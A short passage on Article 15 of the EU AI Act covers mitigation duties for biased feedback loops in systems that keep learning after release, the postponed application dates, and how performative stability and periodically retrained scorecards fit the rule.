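Zhou and colleagues quote Article 15 of the proposed EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must use "appropriate mitigation measures" to address biased outputs that return as inputs. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires them to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback as far as possible.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

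Article 15 sets no numerical test. A performatively stable model would not necessarily comply, because a model can be both stable and biased, as the reversed ranking of videos was. It is also less clear how the article applies to a scorecard that is fixed for a year and then replaced by a retrained version, although the feedback is the same as in a system that learns every day.
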